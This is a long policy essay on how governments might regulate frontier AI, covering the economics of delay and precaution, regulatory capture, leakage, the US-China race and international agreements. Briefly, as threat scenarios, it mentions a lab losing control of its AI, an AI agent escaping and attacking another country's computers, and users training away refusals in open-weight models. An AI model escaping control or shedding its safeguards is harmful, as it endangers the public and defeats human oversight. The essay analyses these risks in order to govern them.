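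Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down. His criticism assumes that about six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, a much more serious delay but still not a halt. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would postpone great benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely.

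### Rules for companies and opt-in certification

Many of these requirements apply to a particular model once its training passes a threshold of computing power. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to the company instead, for example once it spends more than a certain amount on AI research. The break-ins of 2026 support this view because they happened before release and resulted from how companies ran their tests. A company's security, internal use of AI and treatment of employees who report problems also affect all of its models. And a spending threshold goes out of date more slowly than a computing threshold.

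A rule based on company size would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model or modified a model whose weights someone else had published. Rules based on the company and rules based on the model work better together. Rules about security, reporting and pace suit the company as a whole, while tests before release have to examine the model. SB 53 already combines the two approaches to some extent, since its thresholds use both computing power and revenue.

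Ball also proposed an alternative to a mandate in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature could, and a developer that disliked one body's methods could go to another.

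Ball's proposal would remove part of a developer's liability in exchange for certification, but Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing works best when the developer also remains liable. The loss would matter little for an engineered epidemic, since victims could hardly prove the developer's role or collect the full damages, but it would matter more for a fraud or cyberattack that victims could trace. Certifiers that compete for clients might also relax their standards, so the scheme would depend on the government being willing to revoke a lax certifier's authority.

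Joining the certification scheme would be worth only as much to a developer as it expected to lose in lawsuits otherwise. A developer that expected to pay $500 million for customers' misuse would spend up to $500 million on additional precautions to avoid that liability. A start-up with few assets has little to lose in court, so it would gain almost nothing from certification and could stay out of the scheme, even if its model was the one an attacker would choose.

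## How strict should mandatory precautions be, and what could they cost?

Tightening a rule beyond the social optimum costs more than the additional harm it prevents, and some of that cost falls on people other than developers, who would have benefited from a better or earlier model. Technology Policy Institute's *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) argues for this reason that governments should weigh any restriction on AI against the innovation it might prevent.

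### Benefits that developers do not collect

A positive externality is a benefit to people who did not pay for it. New technologies usually have large ones, because competitors copy an invention and its price falls. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators have captured only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations since the Second World War. A company that expects such a small share will pass up some projects that society would want and work more slowly on the others.

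Competition and harm that developers don't pay for can make unregulated development too fast, as in Gan's race model, even though other forces can make it too slow.

Suppose a model earns its developer $3 billion over two years, and that this is 2.2% of the model's total value to society of about $136 billion. A month's delay would then cost society $5.7 billion and the developer $125 million. Society should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.057 percentage points. A developer that would lose $200 billion in the catastrophe would want a reduction of at least 0.063 points. The two thresholds are close because the developer collects 2.2% of the benefit and bears 2% of the harm, so without rivals it would delay by about the right amount.

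The match is a coincidence of these figures, and it disappears under competition. If a month's delay lets a rival take half the market, the developer loses far more than $125 million, but society loses very little more. The match also applies only to delay, because other precautions, such as isolating test computers, take little away from the public.

Copying can also slow a race between labs. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, publication would also inform attackers.

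### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs growth against extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% for each year that society uses it, and each year carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

*δ* · *v*(*c*) < *g*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the left side is 6% and society should go ahead. If it is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should stop at once.

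How long society should keep using the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In this case, with a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a 33% chance of extinction. When the coefficient is 2, well-being has a ceiling however much people consume, and at the same annual risk society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

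Jones also considers a single gamble at the moment of adoption. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the normal death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, so medical progress raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does, except when risk aversion is close to 1. Medical progress can also reverse the effect of giving the future more weight. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

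Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar calculation and reach far stricter limits. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, society should accept an extinction risk of 45% when risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. The gap between that last figure and Jones's 4.9% comes mainly from how they value life and has little to do with AI. Jones fixes the value of a year of life at six years' consumption whatever the risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner let that value vary, and their results imply that it is about 47,000 years' consumption when risk aversion is 2. People who take slightly dangerous jobs for modest extra pay do not value their lives that highly, so Jones's limits are more believable.

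Both models compare taking the gamble with refusing it, but a law on precautions usually involves a choice between taking it now and taking it later or more carefully. A society willing to accept a 4.9% risk would still rather face 1%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the danger.

### How much should society spend on reducing the risk?

A later paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones compares this with the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

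His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If only people alive today count, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. This falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if society also values a future generation as large as the present one. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in a third of cases.

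These figures look too high for the risks Jones assumes. He values removing all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. He appears to count one year of costs but the risk reduction from ten years of spending. If people bear the cost in all ten years, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety at a 1% risk, and the best amount to spend is zero. Justifying spending of 8.3% of GDP would then take an initial risk of 5%, and justifying 15.8% would take 10%. Those are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites, so spending this much is still justified for anyone who trusts that survey, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

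The assumption about how much risk spending can remove matters even more. In the running example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, spending $4.6 billion cuts a 1% risk to 0.01%. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, cuts the same risk only to 0.75%. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Research into how much risk a given precaution removes would therefore help more than a better estimate of the value of life.

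### When waiting teaches society something

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a society that learns over time how dangerous a new technology is. The technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it by the time this is discovered cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely.

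In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. Industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

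The case for spreading a more capable technology more slowly is that it does more damage when misused, and a short delay loses little of a benefit that lasts for generations. The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* adds the condition that the damage must be large.

The long timetable results partly from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain nothing. With growth of 2.6%, the model's formula implies that no industry should adopt the technology for about 18 years. If it started out 20% better, that wait would shrink to about three years, but full adoption would still take about 36 years, down from 43.

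The model also assumes that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting is always informative. This assumption is harder to defend for AI. If dangers appear only in use, a delay without testing teaches little. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn through adoption, generally favours moving faster. Secure trials with a limited group of users would allow some of this learning without exposing everyone to the dangers.

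Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly because they count only part of the damage. A uniform tax slows all of them, but it cannot correct the order in which they adopt different uses if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Barring the riskiest uses until a set date can correct that order.

### Doing the safety work early

Gan measures the burden of safety by the services customers lose. In Gan's scenario, one lab goes through an 18-month period in which AI takes over AI research. The lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. A regulator may shift computing power from customers to safety, as long as the loss to customers is equivalent to no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, or about two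 months of service. Customers lose the same amount under each option below.

| Share of computing spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Early research works better because what the lab learns protects it against all later danger. Customers also lose less, because the lab has fewer computers and weaker models at the start. None of these options delays any capability. If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best schedule reduces it to 14%.

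The 75% again comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match that group's judgement that a stricter regime would lower the risk to 40%. The results are therefore a better guide to timing than to the size of the danger. They also depend on the danger ending after 18 months. If it continues, a fixed safety share that costs customers the same leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

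Once capability research takes more than 64% of a lab's computing power, slowing that research becomes a cheaper way to free up computing power for safety than cutting services to customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, including research, internal use and free users. For such a company, the cheapest way to add safety may involve some delay in capability research.

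Even with the best schedule, the lab's risk of catastrophe is above 50%. Making customers give up 69% of their services reduces the risk to 30%, or to 21% if the lab also slows its capability research. A society that believed this scenario would be unlikely to stop at an 11.5% sacrifice.

### Acting when nobody knows the odds

All of these models require a probability as an input. Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate catastrophe that society should be more cautious when it does not know the probabilities. His argument concerns "fat tails", where the probability of an extreme loss falls only slowly as the size of the loss increases.

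A 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $10 billion. If each doubling of the loss cuts its probability by three quarters, the larger losses add $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and the total never exceeds $20 billion. If each doubling only halves the probability, every doubling adds another $10 billion and the total has no limit. Weitzman showed that having few observations can produce a fat tail, because people cannot rule out that outcomes vary much more than they have seen. For a society that dislikes risk, the expected loss can then be infinite. This shortage of observations applies to AI, since nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

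Taken literally, Weitzman's result would justify spending everything on safety. Nordhaus replied that it depends on special assumptions, including that losing the last of one's consumption is infinitely bad. If society values lives at a finite sum, extinction is an enormous but finite loss. At $1 million each, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion. Weitzman's useful lesson is that the worst cases may account for most of the expected harm, so an analysis based on a typical accident could leave most of it out.

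The precautionary principle is less exact. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version clearly applies to frontier AI, but the words "cost-effective" mean that officials still have to compare costs with benefits. A stricter version would ban an activity until somebody proves it safe. Sunstein has objected that such a principle would forbid precautions too, because banning a technology has its own dangers, such as leaving diseases uncured that the technology might have cured.

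Critics also worry that a tiny probability of a vast harm could justify any sacrifice. The problem is most serious when the calculation includes the trillions of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, accept that this reasoning goes too far for a democratic government, since it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now, but they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* also objects that nobody can predict effects in the distant future well enough to justify large costs today. If the calculation counts only living people, tiny probabilities justify only small sums. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, for example, would be worth $8 million to the whole world.

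The table below applies this reasoning to four precautions with assumed costs. It shows how much each must reduce the chance of catastrophe to pay for itself.

| Precaution | If the catastrophe costs $10 trillion | If it is extinction, at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| Testing programme ($50 million) | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 160 million |
| Better security and safeguards ($1 billion) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8 million |
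| One month's delay of one model ($5.7 billion) | 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| One-year halt to frontier development ($1 trillion) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8,000 |

If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss and has a 0.01% chance of happening, the low end of the forecasts for 2030, the testing programme pays for itself by removing a twentieth of the risk. At that probability, a one-year halt could not pay for itself even by removing all the risk. At 20%, near the high end, it would have to halve the risk. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a thousand should therefore be able to agree on testing and security, and their dispute is about long delays.

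### Could regulators make things worse?

Even a precaution that passes this test may fail in practice if officials know less than the companies they regulate. The trial and approval process that Guerreiro and colleagues propose reduces this problem, but officials still have to understand the trial results. The American nuclear regulator has dealt with a similar problem since the late 1970s by stationing its own inspectors at power plants. A government could afford to station inspectors at frontier AI developers too, because there are so few of them.

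Rules may also address the wrong danger. *Radical Optionality* warns that a government may lock in badly designed rules if it acts early and may lose its chance to act if it waits. It recommends that governments start building the capacity to govern AI now. Hiring experts and gaining access to models are useful whichever danger turns out to be real, while a detailed list of forbidden outputs may be out of date within a year. Legislators can also make a law's more specific duties expire every few years unless they vote to renew them.

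Legal uncertainty can itself reduce innovation. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Patents are only a rough measure of innovation, and some of the lost products may have been unsafe. Companies can also plan for a clear testing duty more easily than for liability with unclear limits, so this evidence counts more against vague rules than against strict ones.

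### Would mandates protect the largest companies?

A $50 million testing programme would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. European privacy law shows how such an uneven burden can affect a market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. In the first week of enforcement, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were strictest.

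The revenue threshold in California's AI law limits this problem, but a smaller company can also build a dangerous model. The government could instead pay for small developers' tests, which would protect the public without driving newcomers out.

Established companies may ask for regulation because it hurts their rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. In American aviation, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly which routes from 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and it admitted no new major carriers. After deregulation, new airlines entered and fares fell. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its safety rules, and flying continued to become safer.

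Safety rules do not have to protect established companies from competition, but they easily can if they give officials control over who may enter the market. Requiring a licence to develop frontier AI is therefore riskier than requiring tests, because an official could refuse a capable newcomer for reasons unrelated to safety. When Anthropic or another leading developer asks for a rule, legislators should check whether it would let any company that passes the same tests sell its model.

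### How many lives would delay cost?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without great medical advances, so he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only existing people count. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and successful AI would give them 1,400. Launching it would raise their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

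That calculation compares launching the AI now with never launching it, but most mandates would only postpone it. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion, die each year. If everyone who survived until the launch gained equally, waiting a year would be worthwhile for people alive now if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If a year's pause cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the scenario Gan used, waiting would clearly be worthwhile. If the risk were only 0.5% to begin with, even eliminating it would not justify a year's wait.

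In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is to reach human-level capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Testing before release fits that advice well. In an introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left out the aim of minimising extinction risk for its own sake, which would favour more caution.

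Drug regulation shows that such delays can do harm. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that, after that change, new drugs reached the American market at less than half the earlier rate. Officials have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them for a harmful drug they approved but rarely notices patients who died waiting for a good one.

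Congress later reduced the delay without abolishing the tests. From 1992 it let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the faster approvals and lost at most 56,000 through drugs that companies withdrew as unsafe. An AI law could likewise make developers pay for enough testers and set a date for each decision. The regulator could postpone that date only if the tests had found a specific danger.

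## Can one country's rules work if other countries do not follow?

A country that makes its AI developers more careful bears the cost itself, but much of the benefit goes to people abroad, who are also safer. Governments therefore face a collective-action problem like the one in the two-firm game.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm, split equally among four countries. Each country has one developer, which has a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe if its government does nothing. The table shows the sum of a country's spending on precaution and the harm it can expect from all four developers.

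| Governments that require precaution | Cost to a country that requires it | Cost to a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $50.7 billion |
| One, counting only its own citizens | $41.7 billion | $39.2 billion |
| All four, each counting only its own citizens | $7.2 billion | – |
| All four, counting everyone | $5.6 billion | – |

A government that acts alone saves its own country $9 billion and gives the other countries $11.5 billion each in safety at no cost to them. The others gain more, but acting still leaves its own country better off than doing nothing. Most of the improvement in the table comes from governments protecting their own citizens. A treaty that made them also count harm to foreigners would save each country another $1.6 billion.

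A small country that would suffer only 1% of the harm stands to lose $100 billion. That is less than the $200 billion its developer already has at stake, so its government has no reason to require extra care. It might even advertise its lack of rules to attract developers.

The example also leaves out rivalry between countries. A government will not adopt a rule that it expects to cost more than $9 billion in lost trade or military power.

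### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a regulated activity moves to places where the rule does not apply. Economists usually measure carbon leakage as the rise in foreign emissions divided by the fall in domestic emissions. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found an average of 14%. At that rate, a country that cut its emissions by 100 tonnes would cause about 14 extra tonnes elsewhere.

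A national rule could push AI work abroad if a developer moved its training or if customers and investors switched to foreign rivals. Suppose the rule cuts a developer's risk from 0.5% to 0.04%, but a fifth of its work moves to a more careless foreign company, where doing all of the work would carry a 1% risk. The total risk is then about 0.23%, which is much higher than 0.04% but less than half the original 0.5%. The rule would increase the total risk only if about half the work or more moved abroad.

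Nobody has measured leakage for frontier AI. Large data centres take years to build and need chips that governments can refuse to export, so half the industry seems unlikely to move abroad quickly. But leakage can be complete for misuse, because an attacker can switch to an equally capable foreign model that has no filter.

### When a national rule still helps

A national rule has the most effect in a country where much of the industry is based. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an article in The Cairo Review, notes that companies in the United States and China lead the world in frontier models by a wide margin. An American law would therefore directly cover many of the most important developers, and American and Chinese laws together could cover nearly all of them.

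A country without frontier developers may still control something those developers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips.

A government can also influence foreign companies by setting conditions for selling to its customers. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. How much such rules protect other countries depends on the precaution. A developer can turn on a filter only for European customers, but safer training or better security for the model's files protects everyone, because the developer trains and secures the same model for all its markets. A company can also choose not to offer a model in the regulated market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model that handled images as well as text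 in the EU, because it found the rules there unpredictable. Conditions of sale also do not cover a model that a foreign company uses only internally.

Some national precautions work whichever model an attacker uses. If a country makes its DNA suppliers screen orders or its power companies fix their software, it is better protected against attacks that use foreign models as well as domestic ones.

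### How much of a lead is there to spend?

Opponents of unilateral rules worry most that a country adopting them will fall behind a rival. After President Trump and President Xi agreed on an AI alert system in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government would oppose "anything to control and stifle" AI, Prokerala reported in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

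A precaution's effect on this contest depends on how long the precaution takes and how long the lead is. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That estimate covers released models, and the gap between unreleased ones could be larger or smaller.

Isolating test computers would use up almost none of those seven months. Protecting a model's files from theft helps to preserve the lead, because a rival that stole them would catch up at once. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model in their own research would use up much more. By the forecast cited earlier, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, which is half to 70% of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might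 slow down a little too, since some of them learn by copying American models. A country can therefore require the precautions that cause the least delay without handing the lead to China, but a halt of more than a few months probably would give it away.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without losing the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

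A year or two is longer than the present lead, so the plan needs either a longer lead or China's agreement. Export controls are meant to lengthen the lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in September Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. His company, Anthropic, has argued this for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to such chips and tools the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. The argument is plausible because training depends on chips, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and also benefits commercially when they have fewer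 chips.

The controls make China's agreement harder to get, because a policy that extends America's lead also gives China reason to believe that a slowdown would leave it permanently behind. Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as a Cold War script, according to the headline of Stan's article. Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

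The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

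If alignment needs one more year of work, export controls and a modest slowdown among democracies might be enough. If it needs ten, no realistic lead over China would last that long, and only an agreement that includes China would be enough. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so relying on the lead alone means betting on the shorter estimate.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities its lead covers, how long it lasts, and why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, America might not control it either. A seven-month lead in a technology that its owner cannot control is worth little, so the case for racing depends on alignment being fairly easy.

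### Open-weight models

Several leading Chinese developers and some Western companies publish the weights of their models. With modest further training, a user can stop one of these models from refusing dangerous requests. A government can bar domestic cloud companies from offering such a model, but it would struggle to keep criminals from downloading it.

National filters still give defenders time to prepare. If the best open-weight model is seven months behind the best closed one, a filter on the closed model keeps a new dangerous ability from most attackers for about seven months. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws the closed model finds, and health agencies could prepare for the pathogens it might help to make. The benefit disappears if nobody uses the time or if open-weight models catch up.

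Open weights do little to weaken some national rules, such as those requiring an American company to isolate its own test computers or limiting how fast it lets its models improve their successors.

### Does China regulate AI?

Chinese AI developers face binding rules, though people who fear losing to China sometimes assume they don't. China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before any comparable American or European law. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, so these companies already need something like permission before release.

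The measures mostly concern content, including whether a model's answers respect "core socialist values". They exempt research and products that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a Chinese developer's internal experiments or a model it offers only to foreigners. A 2025 government framework discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding. China has shown that it can control what its developers release, but these rules do little about the dangers that matter most to other countries.

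China's attitude to a slowdown is less settled than the commerce ministry's reaction suggests. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, finds that Chinese technology and policy circles have met the idea with scepticism but not outright rejection, much as Americans have. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi's speech is weak evidence of what China will do, and he also urged the region's economies to adopt AI faster. But in late 2026 Trump opposed international rules more openly than Xi did.

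### What governments have agreed so far

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026, contains the most detailed promises. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine national leaders, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A list from Canada has six leaders and ten companies (Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026)). Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

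The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing the results that are not sensitive. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Several other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they only "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders. If passed, such laws would help foreign victims.

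The declaration sets no penalties or deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration commits companies to comply with national authorities' safety standards, so its effect depends on what those authorities require.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be accountable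 (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The Secretary-General cannot require any country to act on these requests. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The arrangement between the United States and China is narrower. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the alert system a few days earlier and left chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two countries also plan to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).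 They have not committed to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

Such a hotline could be valuable if an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, because an early explanation might keep officials from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. A government can pass on only what its developers tell it, so the hotline needs stronger domestic reporting laws.

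### Conditional commitments

A government can promise to slow its developers down on the condition that others do the same. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition. It required ratification by at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals before it took effect, so no early signatory risked cutting production alone.

A threat to withdraw can then keep the agreement going. In the four-country example, a government that secretly relaxed its rules from the global standard to the one that suits only its own citizens would save about $0.6 billion. If the others found out and relaxed their rules too, it would lose $1.6 billion compared with keeping the agreement, and would keep losing that much for as long as the agreement stayed broken. Cheating therefore leaves a government worse off if the others notice fairly soon.

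The threat won't deter a government from cheating if it expects a six-month lead in advanced AI to give it lasting military superiority. Someone also has to make conditional promises credible. If each side says only that it will act after the other, both may wait indefinitely. Lifland's proposed pause would break that deadlock, but the country that paused would lose some of its lead before it learned whether its rival meant to follow.

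### Trade penalties for countries that stay out

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes that countries discourage free riding by forming a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from every country outside it. A country joins if the tariff would cost it more than the carbon price. In Nordhaus's simulations, voluntary agreements without penalties collapsed, leaving very small emissions cuts, while fairly small tariffs supported a large and stable club. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs. Members of the Montreal Protocol used a similar penalty in practice by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

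An AI club could tax imports from countries without equivalent rules, or refuse to buy their developers' services. Suppose a country exports $500 billion of goods a year to the members. A 2% tariff would cost it at most about $10 billion a year, which is enough to outweigh several billion dollars of spending on extra precautions. That would be too little to sway a government that valued winning the AI race at hundreds of billions. A tariff also has no effect on model weights that people download for free. Nordhaus recognised that even his climate tariffs would require changes to international trade law.

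Chips would be a much stronger incentive, but only if club members sold them to countries that joined. Amodei's plan keeps the export controls in place while negotiators seek China's cooperation, so China would gain no chips by complying. If the United States offered chips in return for compliance, China could use them to catch up and then leave the club. Selling China access to computing power in data centres outside its borders would reduce that danger, since members could cut off that access.

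A club also needs support from the governments of the largest economies. France and Canada could organise one without the United States, but because the American government opposes strict rules, they might have to penalise the country where most of their AI suppliers are based.

### Checking that a rival has complied

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe systems. Because the two countries do not trust each other, verification is central to the proposal.

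Large training runs are easier to verify than research because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips, and satellites can spot large new data centres. Verification gets harder as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same results from smaller runs, which are easier to hide. Research is harder still to verify, since a few people can develop a better training method without unusual equipment.

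Inspectors inside the laboratories would see more, but they would also see secrets that rivals want. American developers would be unlikely to give Chinese officials the access they give METR, and Chinese developers would be just as reluctant to give American officials that access. Inspectors from a neutral body could reduce this problem, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, but developers would still worry about leaks.

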